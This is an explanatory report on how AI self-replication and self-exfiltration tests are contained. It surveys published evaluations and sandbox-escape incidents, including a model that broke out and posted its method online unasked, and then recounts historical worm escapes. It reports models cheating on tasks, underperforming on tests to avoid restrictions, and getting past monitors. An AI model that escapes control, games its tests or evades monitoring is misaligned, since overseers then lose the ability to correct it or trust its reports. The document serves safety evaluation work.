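# Containment standards for testing whether AI models can replicate themselves or copy themselves out

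## What is being tested, and why can the test itself do harm?

Companies that build advanced AI models and government institutes test whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers, or set up copies of itself elsewhere and keep them running. A model that could do this would be hard to switch off, so developers want to know about the ability before they release the model. But if the model has the ability and the barriers around the test have a flaw, the test itself can cause an escape. Containment means the measures that keep a test from affecting anything outside it: isolation, monitoring, a way to stop the test, and rules for the people who run it.

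### Models, agents and sandboxes

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. After that, anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights in one replication experiment came to about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, so they would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

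On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work through many steps without anyone approving each one. For example, an agent asked to fix a program can read the code, change it, run it, and try something else if the program still fails.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators usually test agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs there away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

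The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that the testing software it publishes works this way and passes the model's commands into the sandbox. An agent can therefore break out of a sandbox and reach the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported accidents of this kind, in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found no case in which a model copied itself out.

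### Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the systems its developer controls. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces a rule of thumb from Leike, who researches how to make AI models follow their developers' intentions. Under this rule, for the near future, a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Leike wrote that a model might self-exfiltrate against its developer's intent, or because a person inside or outside the company instructed it to.

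Autonomous replication means that a model sets up and sustains running copies of itself without human help. This ability overlaps with the ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, but a model can have either one without the other. If a model copies its weights to an outside machine that has too little computing power to run them, the developer has lost sole possession of the weights, but no second copy is running. A model whose weights are already public has no developer's boundary to cross, but it can still spread. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy openly available weights to other machines and start them there.

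Sustaining the copies is a separate problem from making them, because computing power costs money and cloud companies check who is renting it. In February, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models could not reliably pass such identity checks. By July, however, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting with participants from 13 countries, had pointed to existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to pay their own running costs.

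Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control, by which they mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control in a way that is extremely costly or impossible to undo. The system must have the necessary capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A capability evaluation measures only the first condition. But evaluators usually tell the model to attempt the task and give it the tools to try, so an instruction replaces the propensity during the test. The test therefore removes, by design, whatever protection the model's good behaviour would offer in normal use.

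### Why developers test before release, and with safeguards off

Developers cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, and they need to know those abilities before they can choose protections for the released product. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also lists several outside pressures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and reduce. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. Some companies have promised in their safety policies to assess abilities that could undermine human control.

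Developers train released models to refuse certain requests and surround them with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous use. Evaluators often switch off some of these safeguards to find out what the model is able to do. If a model refuses to move a file past a barrier, the evaluator learns that the refusal training works on that request, but not whether the model could have moved the file. Refusals are also unreliable. Singapore AISI cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use.

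So evaluators try to measure a model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 that it runs a cybersecurity evaluation without its usual classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. OpenAI gave the same reason, in a separate post on tests by outside organisations, for why UK AISI disables classifiers when it tests the company's models.

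There is a further reason, perhaps the best one, to turn classifiers off when testing for self-copying. Classifiers run alongside the model on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights file, so a model that copied its weights elsewhere would leave them behind. Singapore AISI notes that developers cannot effectively protect models with public weights this way either. A test with the classifiers on would therefore measure a model with safeguards that an escaped copy would not have.

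"Safeguards off" can mean several setups. In the tests behind Anthropic's July report, the models ran without the company's usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Evaluators sometimes go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which developers have not trained to refuse. Accurate measurement is a reason to remove safeguards that would stop the model from trying, but not monitoring that only observes, since a person reading a record of the test does not lower the score. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and that testing without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

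### From test to accident

Such a test can do harm outside the laboratory only if five conditions are present at once: a capable model, a task that rewards escaping, reduced safeguards, a gap in the containment boundary, and a lack of monitoring.

There is now little doubt that AI models can break into computer systems in general. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. This doesn't show that they could copy out their own weights, which developers can guard more closely than a test machine, but many of the same skills would help.

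In a self-exfiltration test, escaping may be the task itself, and UK AISI says it increasingly runs evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape a sandbox. A task can also reward escape by accident, because developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that cannot complete one honestly may find a shortcut outside the sandbox. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. OpenAI saw similar behaviour in July, when its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

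A gap in the boundary may be an unknown software flaw, as in OpenAI's case, or a setup mistake, as in Anthropic's, where the models were told they had no internet access but the machines did. Sometimes testers leave a gap deliberately, as when UK AISI left internet access on in some tests of OpenAI's models so that the agents' working conditions would be closer to a real attacker's.

How long a fault caused by the gap lasts depends on who is monitoring the test. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026, and the company found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

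This sequence can happen without the model having aims of its own. Anthropic saw no evidence of such aims in its three incidents. The models were doing what the evaluation had asked, mostly while mistaken about where they were. Because an obedient model can cause the accident too, evidence that a model is well behaved does not remove the need for a barrier.

The five conditions also give less protection than their number suggests. To measure this ability, evaluators deliberately choose a capable model, write a task about getting out and reduce the safeguards. Only the boundary and the monitoring remain to prevent an accident, and both depend on the model's ability. A more capable agent is more likely to find a gap in the boundary that its evaluators missed. Monitoring may weaken as well. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models during training for undermining oversight can produce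 models whose outputs get past the monitors.

### Why an escaped copy is hard to recall

When a test goes wrong in the ordinary way, staff can stop the run, and the agent takes no further action. Damage it has already done, such as leaking data or stealing passwords, may remain.

If the model has copied itself out, stopping the original does not stop the copies. The developer would have to ask whoever runs the machines that hold them, and Leike pointed out that those people could be unresponsive or uncooperative. He judged exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse", because copies and backups are easy to make and every one would have to be found. Replication makes the search even harder because a working copy can make others, as Air and colleagues showed.

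*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to loss of control on whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. An escaped model could move quickly from the first category to the second. The developer can recover a single copy on a known machine with a cooperative owner, at some cost. Once copies exist in places that nobody has listed, the developer cannot confirm that it has recovered them all. A model that escapes from a test is also likely to have reduced safeguards, and anyone who later finds the file could run it.

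Experts disagree about how much harm an escape would cause. Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind newer ones, since improving itself would take a great deal of hardware and first-rate research skill. He thought it might do no more than pay its computing bills, perhaps through crime, and called the result potentially chaotic but not necessarily catastrophic. On loss of control more broadly, some experts consider it implausible and others see a threat to human survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, found only weak evidence that such scenarios are plausible. It attributes this to the immaturity of evaluation science and warns against concluding that the risk is low. These disagreements are about how likely an escape is and what an escaped model would do, so they largely don't affect Leike's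 point about recall. An accident that cannot be undone justifies precautions at a lower probability than a reversible one.

### Containment for an unknown ability

UK AISI says that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations require more secure sandboxes. It also says that it is hard to predict how proficient an agent will be, which tools it will need, or whether it will pursue aims its developers did not intend. To build the right sandbox, evaluators need to know how capable the model is, which is what they are running the test to find out.

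Earlier models give some indication of what the next one can do, and evaluators can test small parts of the task before the whole. But Singapore AISI notes that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after building and releasing a system. It also notes that results can depend heavily on the setup, including the agent's tools and the method used to draw out its best performance, so a model that failed a test may later pass it with better tools.

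According to Singapore AISI, the worst behaviour that evaluators observe in a completed test is a lower bound on what the model could do. Bengio and colleagues report that some models have scored below their usual level on capability tests when told that a high score would bring restrictions, which lowers the measured figure further. The people who design the containment need an upper limit on what the model might manage, and Singapore AISI judges that established evaluation methods cannot yet supply one with high confidence.

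## How have these abilities been tested so far, and behind what barriers?

Evaluators have dealt with this problem by testing parts of the ability before they test all of it. The published tests fall into three levels, from lowest to highest. In a question test, evaluators ask a model about the subject. In a component test, they give an agent one piece of the work, for example copying a file to a second machine, and replace the dangerous parts with stand-ins, such as a simulated cloud company or a harmless file instead of the model weights. In a whole attempt, the agent tries to do everything from start to finish.

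Tests that only ask a model questions need very little containment because the model has no tools, but this also makes them weak evidence. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOCK* that a model cannot replicate itself in practice without tools. A model can also gain knowledge of a subject well before it can do the work. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions from the start of 2024, but began to write workable laboratory protocols only late that year. Because a good score on questions is little more than an early warning, the main published replication tests use agents.

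### 2023 and 2024: real services and a human overseer

On 17 March 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, published an account of its trials of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had given the group an early version of GPT-4 before release. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of models including that early version, to find out whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. Of the 12 tasks, the agents completed only the easiest, with some progress on the harder ones.

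The agents worked from a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, but they interacted with real online services. The main safeguard against harm was a human overseer, who vetted actions that would have had real-world effects or simulated their results so that the actions never took place.

Having a person approve each step is a strong barrier while agents are few and slow. But an overseer can refuse a step only if they understand what it will do, and people can't approve every step across a large number of runs. Nobody could have done so for all the test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, for example.

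Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out the ability in near-future agents. They also warned that once a system can replicate and adapt, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do. That is a reason to test early, while agents are still likely to fail.

In 2024, models still usually failed these tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on actions needed for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and acquiring resources. In one task, GPT-4o had to use a cloud company account to set up an openly available model as a stand-in for itself. OpenAI also prepared easier versions that contained hints or covered only part of a task. GPT-4o scored 0% on the replication tasks over 100 trials, although it completed some of the smaller steps within them.

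### The Fudan experiments and what they showed

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in the title of a paper that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". In March 2025 they published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested thirty models from eight families, running each as an agent with access to a command line. Testing several sizes and versions from the same family let them see how the ability changed as models grew. Raizada and colleagues credit the two papers with documenting attempts at replication, avoidance of shutdown and chains of copies, and note that more capable models got further.

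Researchers disagree about what this work shows. Raizada and colleagues describe this kind of replication as making a separate, running copy with the same functions "on an accessible device". Air and colleagues object that such work shows replication only when the agent already has access to the machine that will hold the copy, and so never has to break in. Raizada and colleagues add that earlier experiments often left out whether the copy lasts, and gave too little weight to the cost of computing power and to limits on how much text a model can process at once.

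The two objections narrow the claim but don't overturn the results. The Fudan experiments are evidence that an agent could copy itself and start the copy without help, but not that it could get past a developer's defences, which is what most readers would take "red line" to mean. The narrower finding still matters for test design, because evaluators should not count on the copying to fail if an agent has already reached an outside machine with enough computing power.

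### 2025: component tests with stand-ins

In 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for separate components of autonomous replication, but not for the whole process. It ran all of them in a sandbox and replaced outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, with simulated versions "where possible", which suggests that simulation did not cover everything. In a simulated test, an agent trying to trick a payment company would be interacting with a program that UK AISI had written.

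Models' success rate on UK AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tasks were simplified, and UK AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate without being told to. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot judge how closely the stand-ins used in the tests resemble the real systems they represent.

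SOCK, the benchmark by Raizada and colleagues, is smaller and much more open. Its five tasks range from copying a file within one folder to placing a copy on a neighbouring machine. They also test whether a program keeps running or restarts after the agent has finished. The agent works inside a container, a software compartment that shares its host computer's operating system. A second container holds a monitoring program that records what happens, and the hardest copying task adds a third to receive the copy. Raizada and colleagues kept people out of the runs so that others could reproduce the results.

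In SOCK, the agent copies its program code, not the model weights. The weights of a large model would not have fitted, because each container had only about one gigabyte of disk space and could send or receive about ten megabytes over the network. Raizada and colleagues chose these limits to make runs comparable and realistic, so the protection was a by-product. They do not state whether the containers could reach the internet, which is the first thing a reviewer of a self-copying test would want to know.

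Eight models each attempted the five tasks, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. Raizada and colleagues grade copying and persistence each on a scale from 0 to 5, and the best models reached level 2 on both. The tasks don't go above level 2, so the results don't show whether the models could reach higher levels.

SOCK's overall score is also a poor guide to how much containment a model needs. Each task score multiplies several factors together, including speed, economy and how little the agent's activity stands out. An agent that takes exactly the expected time on a task gets half the marks for speed, which halves its score for that task. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one very low result pulls it down sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58, because it was slow and expensive on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only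 two and scored 52.76. The number of tasks a model passes is a better guide to how strong a barrier to build, since a slow and wasteful agent can still escape.

### What splitting the task gains and loses

Splitting the task makes testing much safer, because no single run needs to combine a capable agent, the real weights and an open route to the outside. If the barrier around a copying test fails, the file that gets out may be a dummy, and if an agent misuses a simulated bank, nobody loses money. Small tests also take few resources to repeat, which allowed UK AISI to measure a trend over two years.

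Testing the component tasks gives weaker evidence than testing replication as a whole, and how much weaker depends on whether the model passes or fails. UK AISI says that if models cannot perform all the component tasks, they "likely can't autonomously replicate". A developer could use such a result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every component test could replicate autonomously.

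An agent that can usually do each step of replication may still fail at the whole task. Suppose replication takes five steps, the agent gets one try at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each step will complete all five about 59% of the time. At 60% per step, it will complete them about 8% of the time. Real agents don't fit these assumptions. They can retry after a mistake, which improves their chances, but they also carry errors from one step to the next, whereas a component test gives them a clean start each time. GPT-4o completed some small steps but no whole tasks. UK AISI saw the same pattern in a biology design exercise, where models could find the separate parts but struggled to put them together in the right order.

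Even the argument from failure depends on a correct list of the steps an agent has to take, as UK AISI acknowledges when it says that its conclusion holds "under the model we are considering". A step that looks necessary may be only one of several routes. For example, an agent that cannot pass a cloud company's identity check could still obtain computing power by breaking into someone else's machine, as the agents did in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

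A more serious difficulty is that component tests give their best evidence while models fail them. A developer can argue fairly convincingly that a model with a 5% success rate cannot replicate itself, but at 60% that argument barely holds, and the component tests cannot show how close the model is to completing the whole process. To find out, evaluators must then test full replication attempts, using the models for which such attempts are most dangerous.

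### 2026: steps nobody asked for

All of these tests measure what an agent can do when someone tells it to copy itself or carry out part of the work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from February, describes a test of whether agents would copy themselves to other machines without being told to, because an extra copy would help with an ordinary job. The evaluators asked agents to keep a service running in a simulated environment where demand changed, resources were scarce, and an automated process shut down parts of the service from time to time. They counted a copy only if it was complete and working, with model weights, application code and the software needed to run them.

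Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety testing, reports a test in which the model went beyond its instructions. Anthropic gave an early version of the model control of a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user told it to try to escape and to find a way to send a message to the researcher running the test.

The model succeeded, gaining broad internet access from a system that Anthropic had meant to reach only a few chosen services. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also described how it had got out in posts on several websites that were hard to find but open to anyone. Anthropic describes this as the model's effort to demonstrate its success.

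On the ladder, this was a component test, because the model had to leave a sandbox but not copy itself. However, the sandbox and the internet beyond it were both real, not stand-ins. When the task is to escape, evaluators have to assume that the sandbox will fail and rely on whatever lies behind it for containment. In this case, the next barrier restricted the model to a few services, and it failed too.

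One barrier remained, because the model and its weights were, as usual, on a separate system with stronger protection. Anthropic stresses that the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems, which is true and is the most important fact about the incident. But the user had asked the model to escape the sandbox and send a message, so the test is weak evidence of how well the barrier around the weights would withstand a direct attempt. The posts also did some harm, because they put information on the public internet about how to leave a sandbox.

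Anthropic acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, that its automated monitoring of agents did not cover most evaluations. It kept records of most evaluation runs so that staff could investigate them afterwards, but such records cannot stop a run in progress.

In separate tests, outside organisations examined an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that it was highly capable of escaping from sandboxes with known weaknesses or setup mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, it found no new way out. This suggests that careful, ordinary maintenance still did much to prevent escapes in April 2026. However, the model's performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a longer test might have ended differently. Anthropic also wrote in the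 *Alignment Risk Update* that its own sandboxes may sometimes contain setup mistakes that an attacker of this ability could use.

### 2026: whole attempts with openly available weights

A month later, Air and colleagues reported an attempt at the highest level. Their agent broke into a target machine, transferred its own weights in full and started a working copy there. The copy then broke into another machine and did the same, and the chain continued across three machines. Air and colleagues believe they are the first to show a model break in and replicate itself from start to finish. Raizada and colleagues had already credited the Fudan group with chains of copies, but in Air's experiment each copy also involved a break-in.

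The testers ran the same test on two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The weights of these models are not openly available, so the testers used those of an open Qwen model as a stand-in. Opus 4.6 broke into the target and installed the stand-in 81% of the time, while GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often.

Anyone can already download open weights, so an accident would not have released a secret. It could still have released a working agent that breaks into computers and copies itself. A dummy file cannot do this, so a test of a whole attempt needs stronger containment than a component test, even when the weights are public.

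The 81% also doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could obtain its own weights from Anthropic, which would be a different kind of task. The testers gave it another model's weights to install. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic refers to model weights of several terabytes, at least sixteen times the size of the 119-gigabyte file mentioned earlier. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a theft would take longer and be easier to notice, and it requires a second employee to approve access. The experiment included no equivalent defences, because the agent had the file from the start.

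### Where the ability stands in late 2026

The broadest outside assessment is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. In February and March, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

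A rogue deployment differs from self-exfiltration because the agents may stay on the company's own machines. According to Anthropic, it need not involve a new copy of the weights, since an agent could instead gain special access to a model that is already running. METR's finding therefore concerns something easier than self-exfiltration, and the company could still switch off the machines.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one of which was to hack METR's own systems) and reports of real incidents. Agents did well on tasks where they could easily check their progress, and completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When they cheated on hard tasks, they did so to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent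 that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, whereas the researcher could plan in private. METR judged that monitors reading the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. The conclusion depends on the assumption that models keep reasoning in words that a monitor can read.

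Anthropic reached a similar judgement in its April *Alignment Risk Update*. It wrote that leaking weights undetected would take considerable planning and knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Running a self-supporting operation outside them while avoiding detection would demand sustained work "likely near or beyond the limits" of Mythos Preview. The company thought that if the model did make an attempt, it would most likely be as an extreme way around an obstacle in a long and difficult task. It rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by the model as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

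Both judgements are about models from early 2026, and newer ones are stronger. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the best overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. It also raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's recent documents contain less direct evidence on this question. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity, one level below the top of its scale, and below High for AI self-improvement. Neither rating measures whether a model could copy itself out, although skill at breaking into systems is clearly relevant. METR tested one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, using a version that OpenAI provided without the usual safeguards. METR accessed the model through a connection to OpenAI's servers, so the weights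 never had to leave the company. The result was hard to interpret because the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated certain behaviour in the runs (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic settings. The same overview describes a worrying trend in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, and METR's reassurance about monitors depends on people being able to do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

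Agents have left real sandboxes, and they have copied open weights from one vulnerable machine to the next. None of these publications reports a company's closed model taking its own weights out, or a copy supporting itself for long outside anyone's control. The best evidence that such an operation was still too difficult comes from METR's assessment in the spring of 2026. METR also warned then that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessment that ran from August to October.

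## What does the history of escaped code teach about containment?

Evaluators can study older accidents with simpler programs, but no company is publicly known to have lost a model's weights in a test. In the early 1970s a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, an American research company, wrote Creeper, which moved from computer to computer over the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. A later version also copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, moved through the same network to find the copies and log them out. Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount this in *The "Worm" Programs* as background to their own experiments, one of which they lost control of.

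People wrote up the best-known cases mostly because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often such experiments fail. They do show which precautions worked and which didn't.

### Xerox's worm and its stop signal

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network and many were idle at night. They wanted to run one large computation across the idle machines. Their program, which they called a worm, ran as linked pieces on several machines. When one machine dropped out, the other pieces found another idle machine and copied the program onto it. The worm could not take over a machine that someone was using. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to a machine's own disk, so that their colleagues would trust the program.

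One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed every computer it reached and kept looking for more. They could not tell which machines were still running it, and some were in locked rooms.

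Shoch and Hupp had prepared for trouble because of what they called "an ill-formed but very real concern". They had a separate control program, which sent a message over the network that stopped every piece of the worm. The message could not revive the machines that had already crashed, and they were left with 100 dead computers around the building.

Shoch and Hupp had assumed that the worm would stay at the size they set. Apart from the suspected corruption, they found that an ordinary network fault could make it grow. If someone disconnected the cable between two halves of a worm, each half treated the other as lost and replaced it, so there were too many pieces when the connection came back. They then wrote a "worm watcher", a program that logged the worm's activity and could shrink it or shut it down if it grew past set limits. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble,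 one of them for more than a month.

### Cohen's virus and the ban that followed

A virus attaches itself to another program and spreads when people run that program, whereas a worm spreads by itself. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a student, proposed to a computer security seminar that he test how serious a threat viruses could be. His lecturer, Len Adleman, recalls in WeLiveSecurity's *Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term* (2017) that the department's entire faculty, students and administrators shared the computer Cohen used. The chairman approved the test, saying "Sure, why not?"

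The controls were stricter than that approval suggests. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) explains that he carried out every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread without him. He added tracing to record where it went, kept its code in encrypted pieces, and cleaned the infected files afterwards. In each of five trials he gained full control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. He had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him. Even people who knew about the test ran infected programs.

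Cohen's containment held, but the administrators still banned all further security experiments on the system. They also banned extra logging that might have helped them detect a real virus. Cohen then spent months negotiating for trials on other systems and offered to let the staff observe everything, but they refused. He argued that such bans stop only the people who would have followed the rules anyway. His complaint is reasonable, but the administrators had just watched a student take over a machine that a whole department relied on.

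In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a different computer, under an arrangement that met both concerns. The machine ran nothing else during the experiment and had its own disk, one terminal and accounts created for the purpose. The virus infected one file at a time so that about ten observers, including administrators and security officers, could follow it. The trial showed that a virus could move from a lower security level to a higher one, but it could not measure how fast the virus would spread among real users because the machine had none.

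### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. According to the appeal judgment in his case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to demonstrate that network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely but use too little computing time to disturb anyone's work.

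To keep the load down, the worm limited its copying mainly by checking whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that other programmers would use this check to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself anyway in one case out of seven. He expected routine shutdowns, which happened every week or two on a typical machine, to clear the extra copies. But the worm reached the same machines far more often than he had estimated, and copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

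The slowdown also alerted people to the worm. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, puts the release shortly after 7:26 p.m. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, dates the first reports to 9 p.m. in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). By early morning, the worm had infected thousands of machines.

Nobody knows how many thousands of computers the worm infected. Newspapers gave a figure of about 6,000, which reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying that share to the whole internet. GAO points out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. That range has the better basis because it drew on more than one site,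 but no organisation was responsible for counting. The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

Morris had no prepared way to stop the worm. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes Cornell's investigators as finding that he made only "minimal efforts" to halt the spread. University programmers did the most to stop the worm, by taking it apart and publishing fixes for the flaws it used. Most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after its release.

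Many sites had disconnected themselves from the internet in the meantime. This worked in the short run, but it also cut them off from news of the repairs, and some had reportedly still not reconnected almost a month later. Classified government systems were already physically separate from the internet, and the worm never reached them.

The computer scientist Doug McIlroy doubted that it would have helped for Morris to try the worm on an isolated network first. In a message quoted on a mailing list by G (2017), he said he thought such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, because "once every host was infected, all would go quiet". McIlroy may have been too pessimistic about this particular worm, because its one-in-seven rule would have kept adding copies on a small network too. But he was right that a small sealed test can miss a fault that depends on the size of the network.

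A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to cause damage. Cornell's investigators had accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences.

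During the outbreak, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and several groups duplicated one another's work. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with a five-person centre at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could coordinate a response and recommend action, but it had no authority to give orders.

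### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm built as a weapon to sabotage industrial controllers. It had to leave its makers' laboratory, but they intended it for a particular target, probably Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* attributed it to a secret American programme.

Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, some 60% of them in Iran, and connections from more than 155 countries. The count includes only machines that could contact the worm's control servers, so the true number was probably higher. A security company reported the worm in June 2010, almost a year after the earliest infection traced in the dossier.

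There are two accounts of how the Stuxnet worm got out. Sanger reported that a programming error let it escape from the Natanz plant. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), he says that an engineer's computer picked up the worm there and later went online, and that the worm "did not detect that its environment had changed". The security company Symantec instead traced the spread to computers outside Natanz. Each copy of the worm carried a log of the computers it had passed through, and those logs began at five organisations that Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, describes as closely linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Errors and design flaws let the worm spread from one of these companies to many other computers in Iran and abroad.

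The logs are better evidence than officials' recollections, although the samples analysed in 2011 traced only about 12,000 infections. In both accounts, the worm crossed a boundary that its makers had relied on. The target computers had no internet connection, but people carried files and equipment between them and other computers. The worm got in through these transfers and escaped through similar ones after it had infected companies with partners elsewhere.

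A copy of Stuxnet on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and later versions were set to stop infecting machines after a date in June 2012. These limits slowed the worm's spread but did not confine it. A more useful limit was that the worm altered only a specific type of industrial system, so it had nothing to sabotage on most of the computers it reached.

After the discovery, Microsoft patched the flaws the worm had used, and the issuer revoked two stolen digital certificates. Symantec worked with CERT and others to warn the owners of infected machines. Falliere and colleagues still expected worms of this kind to keep spreading among unpatched computers.

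### Tierra, a program with nowhere to go

Thomas Ray wanted to study evolution using short programs that changed over generations because they copied themselves imperfectly. Ray (1995), in *The Virtual Computer*, warns that if such programs ran directly on real computers, they might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. So he built Tierra, a simulated computer whose instructions no real machine uses. The programs could run and copy themselves only inside the simulation, because outside it they were just data.

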